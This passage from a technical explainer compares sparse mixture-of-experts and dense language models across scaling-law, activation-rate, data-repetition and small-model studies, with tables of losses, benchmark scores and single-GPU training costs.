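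At equal total size, the sparse model also has a smaller attention cache. Most of its parameters are in the experts, so it is narrower and has fewer layers. The four-expert model above has 18 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers, while the dense model has 26 layers and uses 1,664. At two bytes per number and 8,192 tokens in the cache, the sparse model needs 2.1 GB for weights and 0.7 GB for the cache, compared with 2.2 GB and 1.4 GB for the dense model.

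### When memory is scarce and compute is not

Ludziejewski and colleagues used the law to choose the number of experts for three common GPU memory sizes, where the memory must hold the weights and a cache of 16,000 tokens. A model with one expert is dense.

| Training FLOPs | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
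| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models win when memory is small and the training budget is large. Memory limits total size, so past a certain point a larger budget can only go toward training on more text. Each further token lowers the loss by less, so the dense model's extra active parameters eventually reduce the loss more than the sparse model's extra training text.

The exact numbers in the table are uncertain. The largest training runs behind the law used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so even the first row extrapolates by a factor of two, and the last row by a factor of about 1,900. The law also fits less well for models trained on very many tokens per parameter, as in the lower left corner of the table. Under the law, the best dense models are trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the corrected Chinchilla result. The two fits therefore disagree on how much extra text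 helps, and the sparse models rely on extra text.

As a rule of thumb, the researchers also suggest that a model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on the dense model's token count multiplied by its own number of experts. For example, a four-expert model trained on 32 billion tokens would beat a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 8 billion. The rule does not hold training compute equal. The four-expert model would use about 55% more, because it processes four times as many tokens at 39% of the compute per token.

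### Equal size and compute at 2 and 7 billion parameters

Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. They first searched for a good sparse design, and the best had an ordinary dense layer at the bottom and expert layers above it, each with a shared expert. Routing each token to one expert generally did worse than routing it to several smaller ones, and so did routing it to very many. They also tuned the proportions of the dense models, so neither side had an obviously poor design.

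The table shows some of the models with 2.15 billion total parameters. Training each one took 9.1 to 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so models with lower activation rates trained on more text.

| Activation rate | Training tokens | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 65 billion | 0.4921 |
| 58% | 114 billion | 0.4934 |
| 44% | 147 billion | 0.4899 |
| 35% | 180 billion | 0.4892 |
| 20% | 299 billion | 0.4857 |
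| 15% | 375 billion | 0.4896 |
| 9% | 541 billion | 0.5048 |

Sparse models beat the dense model at activation rates between about 15% and 48%. The best sparse model, at 20%, beat it by 0.0064 bits per character, or about 0.02 nats per token, but was trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model. The 9% model was trained on over eight times as much text as the dense model but did worse, because it had only 188 million active parameters.

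The lead is modest in terms of compute. A second dense model of the same size, trained with 1.75 times the compute, scored 0.4808. The gap between the two dense models suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the best sparse one, far less than the sevenfold saving that Tian and colleagues reported with no limit on total size. Li and colleagues included the second dense model because sparse models usually reach a smaller share of a chip's peak speed. If training the sparse model took 1.75 times as long per FLOP, the second dense model would be the fairer comparison, and it did better at this size.

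The lead was larger at 6.5 billion total parameters:

| Model | Tokens read | Unique tokens | Training FLOPs | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68 billion | 68 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 |
| Dense, more compute | 130 billion | 130 billion | 5.45 × 10²¹ | 0.4594 |
| Sparse, 20% active | 316 billion | 316 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4543 |
| Sparse, two passes | 316 billion | 158 billion | 2.87 × 10²¹ | 0.4549 |
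| Sparse, 4.65 passes | 316 billion | 68 billion | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4590 |

With unique text, the sparse model led the dense model with equal compute by 0.0193 and also beat the one with almost twice the compute. Part of the 0.0193 lead came from undertraining the dense model, which saw only 10.5 tokens per parameter, although the researchers had set 20 as the minimum for sufficient training. A dense model half its size, with 3.3 billion parameters, used nearly the same compute to train on 125 billion tokens and scored 0.4684, so the larger dense model was too big for the compute it was given.

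The sparse model still led the dense 3.3-billion-parameter model by 0.0141, and a dense model of that size would need about twice the compute to close the gap. The sparse model stores twice as many parameters, however, so this comparison is not at equal total size. Both comparisons favor the sparse model, but its lead over a well-matched dense model is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

### Reading the same text several times

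To hold unique text equal as well, Li and colleagues gave the 6.5-billion-parameter sparse model the same 68 billion tokens as the dense one and let it read them 4.65 times, which used the same compute. Repeating text instead of reading new text worsened its score from 0.4543 to 0.4590 and erased about a quarter of its lead, but it still beat the dense model with equal compute by 0.0146. In a similar test with 3.3 billion total parameters, the best sparse model read 65 billion tokens nearly five times and beat the dense model by 0.0076.

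At an activation rate of 20%, two passes over 158 billion tokens gave only very slightly worse results than one pass over twice as much text. At the five other rates tested, two passes gave slightly better results, by up to 0.0033. Repeated text should not be better than new text, so differences of this size may come from chance or from which documents ended up in the smaller set. The sparse models' leads over the dense models are larger than these differences.

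The task scores are less favorable. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues tested the 6.5-billion models on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the scores on six of them, in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Dense | Sparse, unique text | Sparse, 4.65 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| CMMLU | Academic knowledge in Chinese | 31.23 | 31.62 | 32.11 |
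| DROP | Reasoning over a passage | 32.32 | 35.13 | 30.93 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over a story | 35.98 | 35.58 | 48.94 |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 22.56 | 21.34 | 21.95 |

The dense model in this comparison used 1.9 times the compute of the sparse models. The sparse model trained on unique text still beat it on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, but the one trained on repeated text beat it on only four and tied on one. The table has no dense model with equal compute, so it does not show whether a sparse or dense model would do better on benchmarks when total size, compute and unique text are all the same.

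The clearest harm from repetition is the drop on MMLU from 32.92 to 24.57. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing gives about 25%, and the model trained on repeated text did no better. The other two models were not far above 25%, so all of these scores are weak evidence about knowledge. Li and colleagues concluded that repetition harms knowledge and has little effect on reasoning. The table only partly supports this conclusion, since the scores on DROP and GSM8K also fell, while the Chinese knowledge score rose slightly.

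In a newer and broader study, Jha and colleagues compared dense and sparse models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. They matched active parameters and the total number of tokens read, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. Repetition began to harm sparse models at four repetitions and dense models at eight. The sparse models still performed better up to 16 repetitions, but dense models did better at 32. The test by Li and colleagues used four or five passes, which is about where the damage starts in sparse models.

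The damage from repeating training text depended on total parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it hurt sparse models with 80 million active and 158 to 244 million total parameters. This makes sense if the extra parameters provide room to memorize the text. The result also suggests that a dense model of equal total size would be about as vulnerable to repetition. In an equal-compute comparison, however, the dense model would not see repeated text, because its compute budget allows only one pass.

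Jha and colleagues also tracked which expert the router ranked first for each token. After 10% of training, 60% of tokens had the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore receives nearly the same small share of the text on every pass through the data. Dropout greatly reduced the damage from repeating data without making the router more flexible, so the damage probably comes from what the experts learn. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions, but no method fully made up for the missing unique text.

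The amount of unique text also depends partly on how strictly developers filter it. The filtered web collection in that study keeps only 2.4% of the raw crawl. In one test, a single pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. A developer short of good text can loosen the filter as well as repeat the text that passes it, and the researchers expect a compromise between the two to work best.

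### Does the best activation rate depend on model size?

Li and colleagues found that an activation rate of about 20% was best at 2, 3 and 7 billion total parameters. Abnar and colleagues at Apple measured sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use, and fitted a smooth surface to the losses of models with different sizes and sparsities but equal training compute. With no limit on total size, more sparsity always lowered the loss. At a fixed total size, the loss was lowest at some level of sparsity, but unlike in Li and colleagues' results, that level rose with model size until it approached 100%.

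One passage in the paper says that the best sparsity at a fixed model size falls as the compute budget grows, but the closing discussion says that it rises. A falling optimum fits the mechanism better. With a larger budget, a model of fixed size already trains on plenty of text, so it gains more from using extra parameters per token. The memory table from Ludziejewski and colleagues shows the same pattern, with fewer experts at larger budgets.

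Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to undertraining. By their account, Abnar and colleagues trained models with up to 30 billion total parameters on only 10²⁰ FLOPs. A dense model of that size could train on just 0.6 billion tokens with that much compute, or one token for every 50 parameters. A very sparse model would do much better because it could train on a reasonable amount of text with the same compute. The finding would then be correct for that compute budget but of little use, because a smaller model would beat all of these designs.

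Abnar and colleagues describe the same mechanism. They write that sparsity helps a model that is large for its compute budget because it lets the model train on more tokens, and that the largest model is not the best use of a fixed budget. In their view, the best activation rate depends on the model's size relative to its compute. If so, a constant rate of 20% would result from the particular sizes and budgets that Li and colleagues chose.

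Those choices make the two explanations hard to separate. Between the 2-billion and 7-billion experiments, total size and training compute both rose about threefold, and the two changes push the best activation rate in opposite directions. A rough calculation shows how much should be left over. If the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla rule implies, the best activation rate is proportional to

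√C / N

where C is training compute and N is total size. The rate should then have fallen from 20% to about 12%. In the 7-billion experiment, 20% scored 0.4543, while 13% scored 0.4580 and 11% scored 0.4624. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from Abnar and colleagues.

The law from Ludziejewski and colleagues predicts a smaller shift. For the 2-billion experiment, it gives almost the same loss for a dense model and a two-expert model, which activates about 59% of its parameters. For the 7-billion experiment, models with two and four experts tie for the lowest loss, activating 59% and 33% of their parameters. The best design gets sparser as size grows, but the losses of these designs differ by less than 0.01 nats. These activation rates are higher than 20%, perhaps because the law describes models with one full-size expert per token, while Li and colleagues used several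 small ones.

Two larger studies add to the disagreement, but they hold different things equal. Zhao and colleagues derived the best activation rate for a fixed total size and a fixed amount of text, with compute free to vary. The best rate falls from 43% at 20 billion total parameters to 20% at 1 trillion, the same direction Abnar and colleagues found. The largest models they trained had 9 billion parameters, so both figures are extrapolations. When they stopped adding active parameters once the gains became small, the activation rate ranged from 5% to 9%.

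Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained over 670 sparse models and let total size vary freely. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the loss was close to its minimum when a model stored 18 to 25 times as many parameters as it used, an activation rate of 4% to 5.6%. Their models always used 8 of 288 experts, so this ratio changed only when they moved parameters between the experts and the rest of the model, and the result does not show how many experts are best. It does show that a stable optimum can appear in one kind of comparison and not in another.

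Wan and colleagues also explain why such comparisons need to measure compute per token, active parameters and total parameters separately. Attention performs calculations that do not involve stored weights, so models with the same number of active parameters can use different amounts of compute. Three of their designs with nearly the same compute per token had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. Choosing the one with the lowest loss would be correct under a compute limit but could be wrong under a memory limit.

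An experiment that varied total size and compute separately could settle the dispute over the best activation rate. It might train well-tuned models with 2, 7 and 20 billion total parameters at each of several compute budgets, with activation rates from 5% to 100%. The best rate would stay near 20% wherever the models had enough training text if Li and colleagues are right, but would fall as total size grew at a fixed budget if Abnar and colleagues are right. Budgets large enough for even the 20-billion dense model to read 20 tokens per parameter would test the charge of undertraining.

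Li and colleagues ran a small part of this experiment. At 2 billion total parameters and about 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with an activation rate of 19% beat one with a rate of 35% by 0.0010 bits per character. At about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the lead was 0.0020. The lead did not shrink as the budget grew, contrary to what the mechanism predicts, but the budgets differ by a factor of only 1.6 and the change in the lead is smaller than the unexplained differences in the repetition tests.

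Such an experiment would also need task scores. Abnar and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, whatever their sparsity. On reading comprehension, including SQuAD, the sparser models did worse. Switch-C had also scored lower than Switch-XXL on SQuAD. The activation rate that gives the lowest loss may therefore be too low for tasks that depend on working through a given text.

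## Do the gains hold in small models?

Fedus and colleagues also recommended their design to developers without a supercomputer, because models with as few as two experts beat dense ones and fit in the memory of ordinary GPUs and TPUs. Whether the advice holds depends on what "small" means. It could mean that a model has few experts, uses few parameters per token, trains on little text or runs on a single device, and results for one of these conditions are weak evidence about the others.

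### Two, four or eight experts

In the test behind the advice, Fedus and colleagues varied only the number of experts, giving the routed layers of T5-Base two, four or eight. All three models reached a lower loss than T5-Base at the same compute per token. Each extra expert adds about 57 million weights across the 12 routed layers, for totals of about 280, 393 and 619 million parameters. At 18 bytes per parameter, as in the earlier estimate for T5-Base, the largest model needs about 11 GB during training, not counting activations. This supports the point about memory.

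The test doesn't show whether the gains hold in models that are small in other ways. Every model in it has at least 223 million active parameters. Training text was probably plentiful, because the main Switch runs trained T5-Base on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The test included no dense model with 280 to 619 million parameters for comparison. The usual layout of one expert per core would also spread the eight-expert model over eight cores.

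### Small models with plenty of text

Clark and colleagues found the largest relative gains in their smallest models, and they recommended experts for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters. By their scaling law, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts per layer matches a dense model with 55 million. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is 100 tokens per active parameter for the largest model and over 8,000 for the smallest, which has 15 million. A developer with enough compute to train such a small model on that many tokens would normally train a bigger dense model instead.

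Phones and smart glasses are an exception, because the device limits the model's size but the developer can still afford a long training run. *Cosmoes* (Huber, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compares sparse and dense models for such devices. Its sparse models send each token to two of eight experts. Each is compared with two dense models, one with about the same number of active parameters and one with about the same total. All the models trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text, nearly 7,000 tokens per active parameter for the smaller sparse model. The scores below are averages over ten language tasks, on which random guessing gives 32.9%.

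| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 189 million | 189 million | 39.9% |
| Sparse | 188 million | 377 million | 43.2% |
| Dense | 380 million | 380 million | 42.9% |
| Dense | 1.50 billion | 1.50 billion | 48.8% |
| Sparse | 1.37 billion | 3.75 billion | 51.1% |
| Dense | 3.61 billion | 3.61 billion | 52.8% |

At both sizes, the sparse model beat the dense model with a similar number of active parameters. The smaller pair is the cleaner comparison because both models have 19 layers. In the larger pair, the sparse model has 24 layers and the dense one has 16, so some of the sparse model's advantage may come from depth.

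The smaller sparse model also beat the dense model of equal total size, but only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The dense model scored 52.0% on BoolQ, barely better than guessing, and the sparse model scored 58.4%. Without BoolQ, the dense model leads by 0.4 points. Huber and colleagues also tried experts whose weight matrices are products of two thinner ones, which freed parameters for extra layers. This raised the larger sparse model's score to 52.2% but left the smaller one's unchanged.

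OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion total parameters and 1 to 2 billion active ones, depending on how one counts, averaged 49.5% on the same tasks. The smallest Llama 3.2 model averaged 46.7%, and the next size up averaged 54.5%. These models were trained on different data, so their scores cannot separate the effect of experts from the effect of the training data.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

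Most developers of small models have far less text and compute. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues (not the StepFun researchers of the last section) trained every model on about 20 tokens per active parameter. With 50 million active parameters or more, even badly chosen sparse designs often beat the dense model with the same number of active parameters. Adding inactive parameters kept lowering the loss up to an expansion rate of 128. With 10 and 20 million, the dense model beat every sparse design, including those with mixed expert sizes, a shared expert or different balancing settings.

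One of their tables makes the result at 50 million less certain than the ones above it. To measure random variation, they trained one dense and one sparse model of that size five times each. The dense model's average loss was 5.38 and the sparse model's was 5.70, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the dense model did better on all 11 text collections. The sparse model had 64 half-size experts, a design that was among the best for that size in the main results.

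The smallest models also contain much less network than their names suggest, because nearly all of their parameters are in the embedding tables, which cover a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

| Name | Length of token vector | Active parameters | Active parameters outside the embeddings | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 48 | 9.7 million | 0.11 million | 0.2 billion |
| 20M | 96 | 19.8 million | 0.59 million | 0.4 billion |
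| 50M | 240 | 52.7 million | 4.6 million | 1 billion |
| 300M | 832 | 299.8 million | 132.9 million | 6 billion |

Experts replace only the feed-forward networks, which have about 83,000 weights in the 10M model, so expanding them 64-fold raises the model's total only from 9.7 million to 15 million parameters. The choice of which parameters to count also affects how much training data these models seem to have had for their size. The 10M model was trained on about 1,800 tokens for each active parameter outside its embeddings, and the 300M model on 45.

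Li and colleagues suspected that the failure came from combining little data with few parameters, not from size alone. To check, they retrained the 10M models on 4 billion tokens, 20 times as many as before, and the 20M models on 2 billion, five times as many. (One passage in their appendix swaps the two multipliers, but the captions and main text agree on the figures given here.) In both reruns the sparse models beat the dense ones, and the best number and size of experts were similar to those at 50M.

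The reruns show that a model with 10 million active parameters can benefit from experts. They do not show which change made the difference, because each rerun used more text, more training steps and more compute, with the compute close to that of the 50M runs. Li and colleagues describe the result as a compute threshold above which sparse models outperform dense ones.

Switch Transformers includes a control that splits a dense layer into pieces without adding parameters. This split raised the loss at every size, and a small learned function that weighted the pieces for each token, as a router would, did not help either. These results support the paper's explanation that the gains, once they appear, come from the additional stored parameters.

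### A tiny model that gained from experts

In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) found a clear gain in a model with only 14.8 million active parameters. He trained three models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, with the same tokenizer, optimizer and schedule. The sparse model sends each token to two of four experts. One dense model matches its active parameter count, and the other matches its total parameter count. He averaged the losses over three random seeds.

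| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Active parameters outside the embeddings | Loss | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 5.3 million | 1.6545 | 58,100 |
| Sparse | 14.8 million | 21.1 million | 7.1 million | 1.5788 | 54,700 |
| Dense, equal total | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 9.5 million | 1.5608 | 59,300 |

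The sparse model's loss was 0.076 nats lower than that of the dense model with equal active parameters and 0.018 nats higher than that of the dense model with equal total size. The order was the same for every seed, and the standard deviations were at most 0.0025. As training went on, the sparse model's lead over the smaller dense model grew and its gap to the larger one shrank.

The first of these gaps is slightly biased in favor of the sparse model. The smaller dense model represents each token with 320 numbers and the sparse one with 256, so the dense model uses a larger share of its parameters for embeddings. Outside the embeddings, the sparse model uses about a third more parameters per token.

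In a test at this size with one expert per token and no balancing penalty, most layers sent nearly all tokens to a single expert within 100 steps. Adding Switch's load-balancing loss prevented this. In short runs of 40.5 million tokens, using two experts per token instead of one lowered the loss from 2.198 to 2.162, but it also doubled the expert compute because the experts were the same size in both runs. Adding the router z-loss did not change the loss.

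Wael found a gain at a size where Li and colleagues found none. The obvious difference is the training text. Wael's simple stories are much easier to predict than Li and colleagues' mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, so a small model may learn enough from less text for extra capacity to matter. The expansion rate cannot be the reason, because Wael's model stores twice as many expert parameters as it uses, and the designs Li and colleagues tested at 10M and 20M included that rate. The number of tokens per active parameter also doesn't differ much, at about 29 for Wael and 20 for Li and colleagues.

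The two studies may disagree much less about size than their labels suggest. Counting only parameters outside the embeddings, Wael's sparse model, with 7.1 million active parameters, is 12 times the size of the 20M model and 1.5 times the size of the 50M model, for which Li and colleagues also reported gains.

### Gains with little text per parameter

Two studies from November 2026 test the remaining explanation, tokens per active parameter, in models with 50 to 120 million active parameters. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five popular changes to a small language model, including the addition of experts, by training 16 combinations of them twice each on web text. The dense baseline has 51.5 million parameters. The version with experts stores 161 million parameters but uses 51.6 million per token. In seven of its eight layers, it sends each token to three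 of 32 small experts and to one shared expert.

Every run trained on only 300 million tokens, about 6 per active parameter and 2 per stored parameter. Even with so little text, adding experts lowered the loss by 0.096 nats with one seed and 0.100 with the other, more than any of the other four changes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sparse models need more text than dense ones. The newer optimizer Muon gave the second-largest reduction, 0.051 nats. The benefit of experts varied by only about 0.02 nats depending on which other changes were present.

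Sengupta trained only half of the 32 possible combinations of changes, so he cannot fully separate the effect of experts from a joint effect of the other four changes. A joint effect as large as the one he measured for experts would be surprising, since the largest effect he measured for a pair of changes was 0.012.

In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) trained small Greek–English models on 3 billion tokens each, with three seeds per design. Kirouane replaced the dense feed-forward networks of a 121-million-parameter model with 16 experts and one shared expert, and each token used two of the 16. Active parameters stayed at about 121.6 million, while the total rose to 419 million. On new text, the loss fell by 0.079 nats in Greek and 0.112 in English. Doubling the number of experts to 32 raised the total to 759 million parameters and lowered the loss by another 0.022 nats in Greek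 and 0.031 in English. Both gains appeared in every seed and in both languages.

These models were trained on about 25 tokens per active parameter, but only 7 per stored parameter with 16 experts and 4 with 32. Kirouane describes the added capacity as heavily undertrained, but it still helped. Mathematics, the hardest part of the Greek test, gained least from the added experts. This fits the earlier evidence that stored parameters help recall more than reasoning, but the gain may also have been small because the mathematics came from outside the training sources.

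Hobbyists and small teams mostly report that the gains hold in small models. In *ohara-moe-chat-d12*, joey00072 trained a dense model with 162 million parameters and a sparse one with 332 million on the same 1.48 billion tokens, with the same seed, learning rates and FLOPs per token. The sparse model needed 0.8887 bits to encode each byte of new text, and the dense model needed 0.9062. The model in *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* uses 0.34 billion of its 2.7 billion parameters per token and was trained on 5.4 billion tokens, or two per stored parameter. On five of seven tasks, it beat two dense models trained on as many tokens, with fewer active parameters than either.

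### The cost on a single device

These comparisons hold compute or text equal, but someone with one GPU cares more about time. On a single device every extra expert takes up additional memory, and routing splits the work into smaller pieces that a GPU handles less efficiently. The slowdown varies a lot with the software:

| Study | What it timed | Sparse model's time relative to a dense model with similar compute per token |
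|---|---|---|
| Wael | Training, one consumer GPU | 1.06 |
| Kirouane | Training | 1.44 |
| joey00072 | Training | 2.1 |
| Huber and colleagues | Generating text, GPU | 1.8 |
| Huber and colleagues | Generating text, CPU | 1.04 |

Kirouane's dense model took 11.6 GPU-hours to train and the version with 16 experts took 16.7. In the extra time, the dense model could have trained on 44% more text, which would lower its loss by about 0.09 nats, according to a rough estimate from the refitted Chinchilla formula. That is in the middle of the sparse model's lead of 0.079 to 0.112 nats, so with equal training time the two models would probably reach similar losses.

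The same estimate is less favorable to joey00072's model. If a token is about 4.5 bytes long, the model's loss is about 0.05 nats per token lower than the dense model's, while training the dense model on 2.1 times as much text would lower its loss by about 0.2. joey00072 draws a similar conclusion and describes the benefit as quality, not speed. The formula comes from other text and larger training runs, so these estimates show only that experts' time advantage can disappear on one GPU.

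In Wael's case, the dense model with 21.1 million parameters had a lower loss than the sparse one and processed 8% more tokens per second on the same GPU. It did more arithmetic per token, but the GPU did that arithmetic more efficiently. If the larger dense model fits in memory, the sparse model has no advantage in this case.

Choosing between a sparse and a dense model is harder on a phone. On a GPU, Meta's larger sparse model generated 40.6 tokens per second, while the dense model of equal total size generated 42.6 and scored higher. On a CPU, the sparse model was 2.4 times as fast as the dense one, but it used 14.7 GB of memory, too much for a phone with less than 6 GB free.

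Huber and colleagues therefore kept only the active experts in fast memory and loaded the others when a token needed them. Memory use fell to 5.4 GB, but speed fell to 15 tokens per second. They then added a training penalty for switching experts between neighboring tokens. The share of expert slots that changed from one token to the next dropped from 44% to 7%, and speed recovered to 23 tokens per second. The average score fell from 51.1% to 50.7%, still about two points above the dense model of similar active size, which ran at 73 tokens per second on the same GPU.

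### Attempts that went wrong

Some practitioners got less from experts than they expected. In a tutorial, the chip company Cerebras aimed to beat a dense GPT-2 model by about 2% with four experts and at first got half that gain. *From Baseline to DeepSeek*, a New York University course project by monishver11, compared a dense model with five sparse ones on a single GPU and concluded that dense models remain the most efficient choice for most single-GPU training. All runs took 12,000 steps, and the experts were as large as the dense model's feed-forward network.

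| Model | Loss | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.001 | 81 |
| Four experts, simple code | 3.982 | 149 |
| The same with balancing penalties | 4.043 | 151 |
| Expert library ScatterMoE | 4.220 | 125 |
| Expert library MegaBlocks | 4.540 | 103 |
| Two of four experts plus a shared one | 3.937 | 208 |

The published code may explain why the simple version gained so little. It adds the chosen expert's output to the result without multiplying it by the router's probability, so the router gets no gradient from the language task. If the runs used this code, the simple version had four experts and a nearly random router.

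The last model in the table had the lowest loss, and its code does include the multiplication. But it also ran three full-size networks per token, so it used about three times the feed-forward compute of the dense model. ScatterMoE and MegaBlocks mainly change how fast a GPU runs the experts, so the half-nat gap between the simple version and MegaBlocks probably reflects differences in the set-up. monishver11 has shown that experts are easy to get wrong and slow on one GPU, but not that they don't help small models.

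OliverSundaram, in *MoE-Study-Remastered*, reports another mistake. In an earlier model, he summed the load-balancing loss over every layer without scaling it down, so it exceeded the language-modeling loss and dominated training. Switch's weight of 0.01 on the load-balancing loss prevents this. The corrected model, with 69 million active and 201 million total parameters, trained properly on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, but there is no equivalent dense model to compare it with.

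### Text, size or tuning?

The table collects the comparisons at roughly equal active parameters. The step counts for Li and colleagues are based on reading their listed batch of 512 as 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 1 million tokens per step. Active parameter counts include embeddings.

| Comparison | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training steps | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
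| Li and colleagues, 10M | 9.7 million | 20 | 190 | Dense |
| Li and colleagues, 20M | 19.8 million | 20 | 380 | Dense |
| Li and colleagues, 50M | 52.7 million | 20 | 950 | Usually sparse |
| Li and colleagues, 20M, more text | 19.8 million | 100 | 1,900 | Sparse |
| Li and colleagues, 10M, more text | 9.7 million | 400 | 3,800 | Sparse |
| joey00072 | 162 million | 9 | 2,800 | Sparse |
| Sengupta | 51.6 million | 6 | 4,600 | Sparse |
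| Wael | 14.8 million | 29 | 26,000 | Sparse |
| Kirouane | 121.6 million | 25 | 366,000 | Sparse |
| Huber and colleagues, smaller model | 188 million | 6,900 | 310,000 | Sparse |

Size alone does not explain the failures, because sparse models with 10 and 15 million active parameters won when they trained for longer. Tokens per active parameter do not explain them either, since at 20 tokens per parameter the 10M and 20M models lost and the 50M models usually won, while Sengupta's sparse models won with 6. The total amount of text also fails to explain them, since Sengupta's models trained on 300 million tokens and the losing 20M models trained on 400 million.

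The number of training steps is the explanation that fits best. Sparse models did worse than dense ones only in the two sets of runs with fewer than 400 steps, and the first 50 of the 190 steps in the 10M runs were a warm-up at a reduced learning rate. A few hundred steps are very little training even when each step covers a lot of text. OliverSundaram compared his model with an early checkpoint of Pythia-160M, a dense model, which had trained on 537 million tokens in 256 steps. His own had trained on 645 million in 19,669 steps. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity per word was 2,101 for the Pythia checkpoint and 75 for his model. Most of that difference must come from the number of steps, because the two models had trained on similar amounts of text.

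A sparse model plausibly needs more steps than a dense one before it pulls ahead, because its router starts out random and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. In the test by Tian and colleagues, the dense model learned faster at first, and Wael's sparse model increased its lead as training went on. But joey00072's sparse model was ahead at every check, so any early deficit can be short.

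Compute is harder to rule out. Wael's runs used the same compute as the losing 20M runs to within a factor of two, but took nearly 70 times as many steps. That favors steps over compute as the explanation, but the text and the network sizes also differ.

Learning-rate tuning may also have contributed. Li and colleagues used a rate of 0.0004 for all sizes. Their tests showed that the best rate depends on both active and total parameters, and they chose one close to the best for models with over 100 million active parameters. Sengupta tuned the rate for his 51-million-parameter baseline and chose 0.002, five times higher, for a similar optimizer. A rate that is too low hurts short runs most, and it may not affect dense and sparse models equally.

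One way to separate these explanations would be to train the 10M models on the same 200 million tokens, but in batches of 16,000 tokens instead of 1 million, which gives about 12,000 steps. The learning rate would be tuned separately for dense and sparse models. If the sparse models still did worse than the dense ones, they would need more text or compute, but if they did better, the original failure came from the training set-up. Li and colleagues report that a run at this size takes about two GPU-hours.
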